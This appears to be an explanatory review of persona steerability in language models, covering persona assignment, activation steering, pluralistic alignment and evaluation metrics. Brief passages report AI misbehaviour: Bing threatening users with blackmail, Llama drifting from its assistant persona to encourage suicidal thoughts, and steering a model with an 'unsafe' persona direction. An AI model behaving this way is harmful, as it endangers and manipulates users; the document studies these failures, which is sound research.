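# Persona steerability in language models: pluralistic alignment, faithful role-play and its harms

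## What does it mean to give a language model a persona?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A developer or a user can tell the model to answer as someone else, such as a nurse, a conservative voter, Charles Darwin or a pirate. That identity is the model's persona, and giving the model one, by any method, is called persona assignment. The description of a persona can be a single phrase or a page long. *The Pragmatic Persona* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) builds its personas from a social role, a personality, a background and a set of interests. The paper distinguishes role-playing from personalization, in which the answers reflect the user's characteristics.

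Steerability is how far someone can move a model's answers toward a chosen persona or perspective. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, consider it especially important for models that serve people in very different social and cultural settings. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to design AI systems for people with differing values rather than for one averaged set of preferences. It also relies on steerability, because answering faithfully from a given perspective is one of the three kinds of pluralism that researchers distinguish. Steerability also allows a model to play harmful characters, such as a bigot or a poisoner.

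### Many voices, then a usual one

The ability comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far). To generate text, the system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

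That text was written by a vast number of people, and what comes next in a passage depends on who is writing. A complaint about parking continues differently in a cyclists' forum than in a trade magazine for retailers, so a model that could not tell the two apart would predict badly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Continuing the story plausibly requires some model of what Linda believes and what David wants, just as continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama. On their view, pretraining leaves the system able to simulate a huge range of characters, real and invented.

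A model at this stage, called a base model, is not yet a chatbot and may well follow a question with five more, as an exam paper would. Marks and colleagues describe an early remedy from 2021, in which Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. An "Assistant" behaved helpfully in each one, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

Post-training gives a chat model its default assistant persona, the helpful character it plays when nobody has assigned it another. In outline, developers first train the model on curated conversations. Then people compare alternative answers, a second system learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model so that its answers score well on that prediction. In a later variant, a language model judges the answers using a written list of principles.

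After post-training, a model can still produce voices other than the assistant's. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the formatting that marks a conversation, the model didn't write a poem and instead continued the request as if it were a line in a programming notebook's file. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity lies from its assistant mode and concluded that post-training ties models to the assistant character only loosely.

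### Four ways to assign a persona

The most common way to give a language model a persona is through an instruction, usually in the system prompt. This is text that a developer puts before the conversation; the user normally does not see it, and the model treats it as instructions that apply throughout the conversation. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses a personality description of about 50 words. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses more detailed prompts for historical figures, stating who the person was, when they lived, how they spoke and where their knowledge stopped.

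Examples can also give a model a persona. *Persona Non Grata* adds five short dialogues showing the character's typical behavior. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried giving the model up to 32 questions and answers about a person's life without the person's name, so that it had to infer the identity from the facts.

Further training changes the model itself. For each of their personas, Sturgeon and colleagues had another model write 300 answers in character, then trained on those answers. They also tested a more involved method, Open Character Training, which starts from a short document describing the character's voice and worldview. The method trains the model toward answers that fit the document and away from its own out-of-character answers, then trains it on self-descriptions it has written in character.

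Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the trained model alone and intervenes while the model runs. At every layer, the model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a direction for a trait, *Persona Non Grata* takes 200 contrasting pairs of texts, one high and one low in the trait, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean activation (high trait) − mean activation (low trait)

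During generation, the system replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. On a 32-layer Llama model, *Persona Non Grata* does this at layers 8 to 15. The direction v can also come from a different model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) extracts a direction for an "unsafe" persona from a model trained to misbehave and adds it to a separate model.

Each method has drawbacks. Prompting is easy and the most widely used, but *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) notes that a model's built-in tendencies are often hard to override completely this way. The same paper calls retraining impractical for products that must switch personas on the fly. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot do not have.

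Sturgeon and colleagues' checks on Llama 3.3 70B suggest that getting a model to say it is Darwin is easier than getting it to answer like him throughout. With a system prompt alone, the model gave its name, birthplace and era in character every time. On open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) rated its answers only 59 out of 100 for being in character. Training on the 300 examples, with the prompt still in place, raised that score to 87.

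### One question, four answers

If someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, the default assistant would probably weigh cleaner air and safer streets against deliveries and access for disabled people, and might ask which city the user has in mind. That answer succeeds if it is accurate, fair and useful, even if it doesn't sound like any particular person.

Now the system prompt tells the model to answer as the owner of a shoe shop in the centre. The model replies that half its customers arrive by car and that the ban would put the shop out of business. Some real owners would say exactly that, while others would welcome the extra people on foot. The reply is therefore fine as one owner's opinion, but it could badly mislead a planner who took it as the view of shop owners in general. To learn what owners in general think, the planner would have to ask many times, with many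 different personas, and check whether the answers divide roughly as real owners do.

When a model plays a named politician, users can check its answers against the politician's votes and speeches. If a mayor voted for a ban and explained why, an answer opposing the ban fails, however fluent it is. An answer that invents a promise also fails, even if it sounds like the mayor. If the mayor has never spoken on the subject, the model can only extrapolate, and a careful answer can at most make that clear.

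A fictional villain might support the ban because empty streets would make it easier to seize city hall. The villain is invented, so the answer can't misrepresent a real person's views. The user wants menace and a motive that fits the backstory, and an even-handed list of pros and cons would spoil the scene. The villain can boast of poisoning the reservoir, but the text should not contain a method that would work outside the story.

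### Faithful to the description or to the people

"Faithful" therefore has two senses. One is persona fidelity, the agreement between a model's answers and the persona description it received. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) defines it as how consistently the behaviour reflects the target persona's psychological and stylistic characteristics. A long answer can slip out of character partway through. For example, the shoe seller may rage for three paragraphs and then close with an assistant's advice to consult local stakeholders. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) points out that a single score for the whole text does not distinguish the parts that are in character from those that are not.

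Human fidelity is agreement between a persona's answers and those of the real people it is meant to represent. It is the harder standard, and a model can match people's average answers without capturing how individuals differ. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares a model's predictions with people's actual answers to 133 survey items. Across items, the model's average predictions and people's average answers had a correlation of 0.774. To test whether the model captured individual differences, the paper subtracts each item's human average from both sets of answers. The remaining association was small, and richer persona descriptions did not fix this. The spread of the model's answers was also wrong in three of the four datasets.

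The two senses diverge most easily when the description has little detail. "Shop owner" doesn't specify a view on cars, so a furious opponent of the ban and a keen supporter both fit it perfectly, and the model has to fill in the rest from its training. Ziems and colleagues warn that explicit identity labels tend to elicit stereotypes, or outsiders' impressions of a group, rather than its members' views. High persona fidelity is no evidence that a model has avoided this problem. The mayor needs a model that is faithful in both senses, while only persona fidelity applies to the villain.

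### Four kinds of harmful role-play

Harmful role-play is in-character output that demeans people, gives dangerous help or hurts the user. Its four forms differ in how they cause harm.

The most obvious harm is offensive speech in character, as when the villain sneers at disabled residents who object to the ban. A reader who asked for a villain knows where the words come from, which softens their effect, but less so for someone who later reads the passage out of context.

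A persona can be a stereotype even if it contains no offensive words. If a model asked to play an immigrant shop owner produces broken English and an obsession with money, the harm comes when someone takes the caricature as evidence of what immigrant shop owners think. This is a greater risk for a planner who consults simulated shop owners before a vote than for a novelist.

With dangerous help given in character, the fiction makes no difference. Instructions for an explosive work just as well when a villain recites them.

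Harm to the user from the character's behavior builds up during the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues recall that in February 2023 a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. Lu and colleagues report a test conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from its assistant character while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. They call this movement persona drift, and it can happen even when no one has assigned a persona.

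Making a persona more faithful does not prevent every harm. A more accurate portrayal of shop owners removes the stereotype, but a more faithful portrayal of a villain is more offensive and, if the villain is a chemist, possibly more dangerous.

### Does the model mean it?

None of these harms depends on the model believing what it says. Shanahan and colleagues make the best-known argument that it need not. They argue that a chatbot generates whatever continuation fits the character described so far. In their view, the villain and the helpful assistant are both roles, and there is no authentic voice with its own agenda beneath them; it is "role-play all the way down." Suppose a model whose training data ends before the 2022 football World Cup states that France are the world champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, who would say France,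 rather than that it holds a false belief.

A language model playing a character can be compared to an improvising actor. The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final reveal, a different object may appear that fits the answers equally well. On this account, the model likewise keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on, so a user can lead it, deliberately or not, away from the character its designers wrote.

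Shanahan and colleagues limited the argument to base models and called the effect of further fine-tuning on it "unclear." This leaves a large gap, because the chatbots people use have all been post-trained. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to these models, arguing that post-training refines one character out of many, but they leave open whether there is an agent behind the character. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals.

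The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the word "role-play" for the default assistant. In a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he argues that Claude "realizes" the assistant, meaning roughly that it has the character's mental states rather than merely acting them out. Berger and Dung (2026) explain the reasoning in *Mask or Mind?*. If a system never drops a character, calling its behaviour a performance predicts nothing more than saying it has the character's beliefs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic objected that a model will just as readily continue a transcript in the voice of John F. Kennedy, and that it seems odd to say it realizes Kennedy. Berger and Dung think it will be hard to settle the question from behaviour alone, since an excellent role-player, by definition, acts much like a system that has the character's mental states.

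Some evidence suggests that the answer depends on how the model was given the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues inserted claims into the model's side of the conversation that a historical figure would have accepted but that are false today, then challenged it by asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on 300 in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B defended those claims only 14% of the time, against 65% for claims that were true both then and now. It often backed down while still speaking as the character, much as Shanahan and colleagues' account would suggest. After Open Character Training, it defended the false claims that the figure would have accepted 62% of the time. A general tendency to defend any claim cannot explain most of that, because when the figure would have rejected the false claims, the model defended them only 13.5% of the time.

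## Why should a model be steerable to different perspectives?

Whether or not a model believes what it says in character, its developers have to decide which outlooks it should be able to represent. Most research on that choice builds on a framework from "Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways a model can serve people with differing values.

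### One question, three definitions

In the roadmap, M is a model, x is a question and y is an answer. Let x be "Should a city ban cars from its centre?"

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for example for safety. If R is the set of reasonable question-and-answer pairs, the window for a question is

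W(x) = {y | (x, y) ∈ R}

and the model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). One reply to the car question would then set out the case for a full ban, for a ban with exemptions and for leaving things alone. The threshold matters here. When Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, restate the definition, they count an answer as reasonable if the majority would agree with it, which could shut out minority views that the roadmap lets in.

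Steerable pluralism is defined over a set A of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or groups of people. Given a question x and any attribute a in A, the model must produce an answer M(x, a) that faithfully reflects a. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this with a question about car-free streets and an instruction to put access for people with limited mobility first. A steerable model might then support a ban on cars only if adapted cars are exempt, and would leave out the arguments of people with other priorities.

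Distributional pluralism concerns many answers rather than one. For a reference population G,

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

so the model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 50% of residents want the full ban, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, then 1,000 runs should produce about 500, 300 and 200 of each. Someone who asks once gets a single view, and has a one in five chance of hearing the case for no change. An Overton-pluralistic model would include that case every time, which is why Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always satisfy all three definitions.

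In the roadmap, an answer "faithfully" reflects an attribute if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it, which is a weaker standard than the word suggests. This is persona fidelity. It may be enough for an ethical theory, since the theory may permit only one answer. A population also calls for human fidelity, because its members disagree. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for independent human evidence that steering moved the model toward the group, not just away from its default.

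They also point out that calling a model pluralistic means little unless we specify whose answers it should match. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour the ban. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50% support across the city, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### The arguments for pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues' first argument is that developers will want to customize a general model for many users and uses, within the guardrails they set, so they need to know which values the model can take on and how well.

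The second reason is technical. Ordinary post-training fits a model to people's average preference, so it treats disagreement as noise. If half the raters like blunt answers and half like gentle ones, the average may be an in-between answer that neither group wanted. Sorensen and colleagues would treat the variation as signal, which might also make it easier to trace a model's decisions to their source.

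Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* with 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany. Each rated five model responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. In a regression controlling for other traits, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters scored them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White raters did.

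The team then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, varying how they handled disagreement among raters. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on a judge model's scores. Majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and using only the responses on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and their figures show that majority voting discards some of it. But averaging the ratings, which pluralists object to, lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. The experiment also measured only toxicity, as scored by one judge model. It supports keeping minority ratings in the data, but it doesn't show that the trained model serves minorities better.

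The third argument is that one general-purpose model now does the work of many specialised ones, but its developers optimise it for a single averaged objective. They therefore need to measure its performance separately for different goals and users to learn where it falls short. This argument supports pluralistic testing more than pluralistic behaviour.

The last two reasons are moral. Many modern societies value the acceptance of competing values in itself, and Sorensen and colleagues cite defenders of this view from Tocqueville to Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls. Sorensen and colleagues also hold that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity, because exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation and unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Neither reason settles how a single model should behave, since a society could also get its diversity from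 many models with different outlooks, as it does from newspapers.

The argument for steerability in particular is that if developers align a model so heavily with one outlook that nobody can change it, the model is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. Sorensen and colleagues add that studies find the default outlook of many models often skews male, White, American, liberal and wealthy.

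An Overton-pluralistic reply would partly answer this complaint, because everyone would find their view in it. But it fails people who need a model to stay within a single perspective, such as a pastor drafting a sermon, a student preparing the other side of a debate or a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue. Sorensen and colleagues mention writing assistance, therapy, creative work and the simulation of social systems among the uses of steerability.

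### Benchmarks for steering and for juries

Most benchmarks rank models by one score. A trade-off steerable benchmark instead checks whether a single model can strike different balances between several objectives on request. Each balance is a function f that combines the objectives into one number, for instance f = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂, where the weights say how much each objective matters. Let M_f be the model when someone has steered it toward f. The model is steerable if no other setting does better on f than M_f does, and the roadmap suggests scoring it by

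Σ f(M_f), summed over all the functions f in the test.

Suppose a test scores a model out of 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness under each of two instructions. It weights the scores 0.8 and 0.2 under the first instruction, and 0.2 and 0.8 under the second. A model that scores 9 and 4 under the first and 5 and 9 under the second gets a total of 8.0 + 8.2 = 16.2. A rigid model that scores 7 and 7 under both gets 14. But a rigid model that scores 9 and 9 under both would get 18, so the total mixes steerability with general quality, and testers who want to measure steerability have to report it separately.

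Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark built on weights assumes an exchange rate between values. Many philosophers who believe in plural values think that some of them, say liberty and safety, are incommensurable, meaning that no such rate exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection to multi-objective methods in general. A system can represent many defensible compromises, but it must pick one when it acts. It then needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human to decide each case, and relying on humans does not scale. Steerability at least makes the weighting explicit and lets the user choose it, but that helps little when the choice affects other people, as a ban on cars does.

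Jury-pluralistic benchmarks are meant for such shared decisions. The tester picks a jury of n people and estimates a function jᵢ(x, y) for each, which gives the value that juror i places on answer y. A welfare function then combines the values. One family of them is

w_α = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where α sets the aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the plain average, and as α grows without limit it becomes the score of the least satisfied juror. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place.) Suppose three jurors give one answer 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 5. The first wins on the average, 6.3 to 5.7. The second wins on the geometric mean, 5.6 to 4.3, and by the worst-off juror, 5 to 1.

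Choosing α and choosing the jury are therefore both moral choices. The method also needs a lot of data on each juror, and it assumes that a rating of 6 means the same thing from one person as from another. It produces a single compromise answer for everyone, whereas a steerable model gives different people different answers.

### Does post-training narrow the range?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that current alignment methods reduce distributional pluralism. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text in the proportions in which people wrote it, so it should express common opinions more often than rare ones, but nothing in post-training preserves those proportions.

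They compared models before and after post-training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One held 741 questions from international opinion surveys that people in both Japan and the United States had answered. The other was a 120-item personality test. For each question, they took the probability the model gave each answer letter, averaged it over five versions of the prompt, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance to the distribution of human answers. That distance is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

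| Model, before → after post-training | Japan | United States | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

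The distance grew in every comparison except GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution with GPT-3 because they could not confirm that one of the two available versions was developed from the other.

The base models did not match the public's answers either. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, and every model in the table was further than that from both countries. Part of the explanation is that base models spread their answers more widely than people did, while most post-trained models spread them less widely. Entropy, which measures this spread, was just under 1 for people on the survey questions, between 1.19 and 1.40 for the base models, and between 0.51 and 0.81 for all the post-trained models except Alpaca.

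A base model might therefore come out closer to the human answers just by spreading its probability widely. To check, the team shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which leaves the entropy unchanged. The distance rose from 0.33 to 0.45 for base Gemma on the Japanese answers, but only from 0.47 to 0.51 for the smaller base LLaMA2. Some base models had evidently learned which answers were popular, while others had learned little more than to spread their probability widely. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

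The loss may also have brought a benefit. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) gave Llama 2 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, before and after post-training, and sampled five answers to each. The base model mostly took one side. The chat model's answers were about eleven times as long, more similar to one another, and far more likely to present both sides. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, most of what the base model mentioned and the chat model left out was unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training trades distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism.

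That is probably a good trade for someone who wants advice, but it is a bad one for a planner simulating a survey, since real residents rarely reply with both sides of the argument. The conclusion that nothing of value was lost is also somewhat doubtful, because GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, judged both what was missing and what was helpful. Despite the gain in Overton pluralism, Shetty and colleagues report that current models score only about 0.4 out of 1 on a measure of how well they cover survey participants' views. Neither experiment measured whether post-training makes a model harder to steer.

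### Building pluralistic models

An early system, Modular Pluralism, leaves the main model unchanged and surrounds it with smaller models, each trained on text from one community or political camp. As Shetty and colleagues describe it, the main model produces an Overton-pluralistic answer by summarising all the small models' comments, a steered answer by selecting and building on the comment that fits the requested attribute, and a distributional answer by combining the probabilities that result from each comment. Developers can add a missing community by training one more small model, but they need data from that community and enough computing power. Later systems replace the small models with prompted personas or activation steering.

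The choice of which communities to model affects much of the result before any weights are set. Wu and Bodhwani note that no weighting can restore a perspective that has no model in the pool. If every community gets equal weight, splitting one into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) steer a language model without training it. Their method shows the model a few worked examples, has it reason about how candidate responses compare on fine-grained attributes, and chooses the response that best fits a user's preferences. On two benchmarks they built for it, one from a collection of moral judgments and one from ratings of assistant answers, it outperformed the earlier methods they tried. This is a limited kind of steerability, because the model picks among existing answers instead of writing one from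 the requested point of view.

Reinforcement learning can instead build the behaviour into the model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, start from a large set of everyday situations, each with at least five distinct perspectives on it. The model writes several answers to each situation, and a second model matches the perspectives in every answer one-to-one with those on the list. The reward is

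R = α₁ · coverage + α₂ · uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of listed perspectives that the answer matches, uniqueness is the share of the answer's own perspectives that are not near-repeats, and the last term rewards a tidy layout. Training then makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely. On an automatic measure of coverage, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 when simply told to give several perspectives and 46.7 after training. The trained model beat a 20-billion-parameter model by 37% and a modular system by 19%.

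So a small model can learn to cover many views without being asked. It is less certain what counts as a view, because a machine wrote the original perspectives and people only reviewed them. The reward also doesn't penalize an answer for adding a distinct perspective that nobody holds. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity, the share of a model's perspectives that people support, alongside coverage.

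Steering has received more work than Overton pluralism, but Shetty and colleagues call it "far from solved". Some critics think the whole programme measures the wrong thing. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), the point of pluralism is to keep real conflicts of value visible while people deliberate, and no statistic about a model's outputs can guarantee that. A model steered to each user's outlook could even hide those conflicts, if the cyclist and the shop owner each hear only their own side. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the three definitions leave out how power and institutions shape the values people express. Both criticisms apply much more to a model that people use to settle something together than to one that helps a novelist.

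### Who draws the acceptable range?

The roadmap acknowledges two limits on steerability. One is that steering to a broad attribute invites stereotypes, because it ignores differences among the people it covers. In Ali and colleagues' data, raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed about toxicity at only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. A model steered to "women" or "conservatives" therefore has no single view to represent. Narrower groups help only up to a point, since each further division leaves fewer real people to check the model against.

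The other limit is that developers may have to exclude some attributes, and Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example. They want models that people can align with many attributes "within an acceptable range". They admit that the choice of attributes may be subjective or arbitrary, and they leave the range for others to debate.

This is awkward for a theory meant to avoid a single standard. If developers set the range of outlooks by majority vote, they exclude some merely for being unpopular, but if they rely on their own moral convictions instead, they impose those convictions on everyone else.

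In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) conclude that a single standard is unavoidable and should come first. They propose a minimum standard that applies whatever a user or culture prefers, which is that a model should be competent within the bounds of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Once a model meets that standard, it should adapt freely in language, manners and real trade-offs such as growth against conservation. They argue that a model that gives every group its typical view offers a choice of biases rather than removing bias. They cite surveys to show how much their standard excludes. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable.

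These cases are most damaging to distributional pluralism. A model that matched world opinion would recommend smacking to a fair number of parents asking for advice. Steering on request is easier to defend, because a student who asks for the case in favour of smacking knows the answer will be one-sided. It is harder to defend when the user means to act on the answer, as when someone wants help arranging a bribe according to local custom.

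Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that the floor is itself a product of Western culture by arguing that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own estimates, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. That is a good reason to have a floor, but they need a further moral standard to exclude everything they want to exclude. They say that views on gender roles have no such outside check, which by their own criterion seems to put those views among the trade-offs on which a model should adapt, yet they place misogyny below the floor. Physical punishment of children in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions by the count they cite, so lawfulness does not rule it out. Harm to children might, but only for someone who has already decided that it outweighs parental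 authority.

Another reply is that people can share limits without sharing values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles among people who will keep disagreeing. He draws on Rawls's idea that people can endorse the same principle for different reasons. A Catholic, a socialist and a libertarian may each have their own reasons to reject a model that calls for driving immigrants out of town, and still disagree about cars. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that the affected parties negotiate high-level standards for how a system should behave, without agreeing on every detail of how developers build it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) looks to public deliberation so that a model's written principles reflect more than the judgment of a small engineering team.

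Kazeev and Phan answer that people who accept floor-violating values may simply ratify those values when they negotiate. Anyone who would reject that result is relying on a standard from outside the negotiation, so the acceptable range does need some kind of common standard. Pluralists can still claim that this standard may cover far less than a complete set of preferences and that it leaves most disagreements unresolved. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Sorensen and colleagues always placed customization inside guardrails, and Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor with their reasons and let affected communities contest it.

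## How can one tell whether a model has adopted a persona?

Once developers have chosen the perspectives a model should be able to take, they need to check that it takes them. Reading a few answers isn't enough, because readers who expect a particular persona tend to see it even in generic answers. Researchers mainly use four measures, which compare a persona's answers with the stance in its description, the same model's answers under a different persona, a survey of real people, or the model's default behaviour.

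### The share of statements that support a stance

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave each persona a demographic group and a stance, such as a political liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Each model wrote 50 statements in character. GPT-4 then read every statement alongside the stance and its opposite, and chose the one that the statement was more likely to support. If s of n statements support the assigned stance, then

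steerability score = 100 × s / n

Suppose a model plays a shop owner who opposes a car ban, and 43 of its 50 statements oppose the ban, for a score of 86%. That score is weaker evidence that the model has adopted the persona if it also opposes the ban in 40 of 50 statements without one. A model could also reach 86% by repeating one argument 43 times, so Liu and colleagues measured the variety of the statements separately. Many personas can also score well while sounding nearly alike, which researchers call persona collapse.

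Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute, though they would be easier to run. The stance a model chose in a survey question matched the one it was easier to steer toward only 51.5% of the time.

### The shift in log odds

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, isolate the effect of a single attribute. Their prompt contains a one-sentence persona, a situation and two options, A and B. They read off the probability that the model gives each option and compute the log odds

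z(P) = ln p(A | P) − ln p(B | P)

for a persona P. Then they change one attribute, such as age, leave everything else alone and take the difference:

d = z(P₁) − z(P₂)

Let A be support for the car ban. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 as a 25-year-old and 0.5 as a 70-year-old, the log odds are 1.39 and 0, so d = 1.39. A move from 0.98 to 0.995 gives almost the same d, although hardly any answers would change. A large d shows that the attribute affects the model's answers, but not that the effect matches real opinion, because d would be just as large if real 70-year-olds supported the ban more than real 25-year-olds.

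### The distance from a survey

Human fidelity requires a comparison with real answers. Sorensen and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" costs less than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". For K ordered options spaced evenly from 0 to 1, it is

W = (1/(K−1)) Σ |F_model(k) − F_people(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K−1

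where F(k) is the share of answers that fall on option k or an earlier one.

Suppose again that 50% of residents want the full ban, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. A model that always chooses the full ban is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 away from the residents' distribution. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the three options is 0.15 away. A model can therefore pick the most popular answer every time and still match the residents less closely than random guessing would.

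Something similar happened in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), in which Lutz, Sen and colleagues gave five open models 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the models' answers with those of eight groups defined by race and gender. Random answers were 0.25 away from the human ones. The small OLMo-2-7B averaged 0.13, but Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random. The Llama model was good at identifying the majority view, and its poor score came largely from overconfidence, since it put a probability above 0.999 on a single option in 88% of cases.

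A good score can also mislead, because where two groups hold similar views, a model could come close to both by always answering as an average American. One therefore needs to compare the distance with that of the same model's answers without a persona.

### The steerability index

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, build that comparison into the measure. They first establish a baseline profile of how the model behaves before anyone steers it. They ask the model whether it would say each of a set of statements, and it must answer yes or no. Each statement expresses one end of a dimension such as agreeableness, and the questions cover both ends to offset a general tendency to answer yes.

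The answers determine a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). An answer that points to the positive end adds δ to α, and an answer that points to the negative end adds δ to β, where

δ = 2(c − 0.5)

and c is the dataset's confidence that the statement belongs to the end on its label. A statement with c = 0.9 adds 0.8, while one with c = 0.5 adds nothing. A model that finishes with α = 35 and β = 15 has an average of 0.70, so it is fairly agreeable by default.

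Miehling and colleagues then put k statements from one end of the dimension into the system prompt as principles for the model to follow, where k is the steering effort. They measure the profile again using statements that were not among the principles.

The index records how much closer the model has moved to the end it was steered toward. Let p be the baseline profile and p⁺ₖ the profile after k positive statements. Let p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ be the profiles of a model that answers every question toward the positive or the negative end. With W again the Wasserstein distance,

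γ⁺ₖ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(p⁺ₖ, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

and the negative index γ⁻ₖ has the same form, with distances to p̂⁻. To see how it behaves, place the two extremes at 1 and 0. If friendly principles raise the average from 0.70 to 0.85, the distance to the top falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the index is 0.15. If hostile principles lower it to 0.25, the distance to the bottom falls from 0.70 to 0.25 and the index is 0.45. Zero means that the model did not move, and a negative number means that it moved the wrong way.

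Because the denominator is the length of the whole scale, not the room left in one direction, this model could never score above 0.30 for friendliness, even if it obeyed perfectly. A low index may therefore mean that the model started near the end of the scale.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because the six models, from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Across 32 dimensions, their baselines were often far from neutral. Phi-3-mini, for example, was almost at one end of the scale for openness. Steering was also lopsided. With a single statement, Llama 3 8B had an average index of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative, and Granite 7B had 0.05 and 0.16. (The paper prints the negative-direction figures with a minus sign.) More statements usually moved a model further, but not always.

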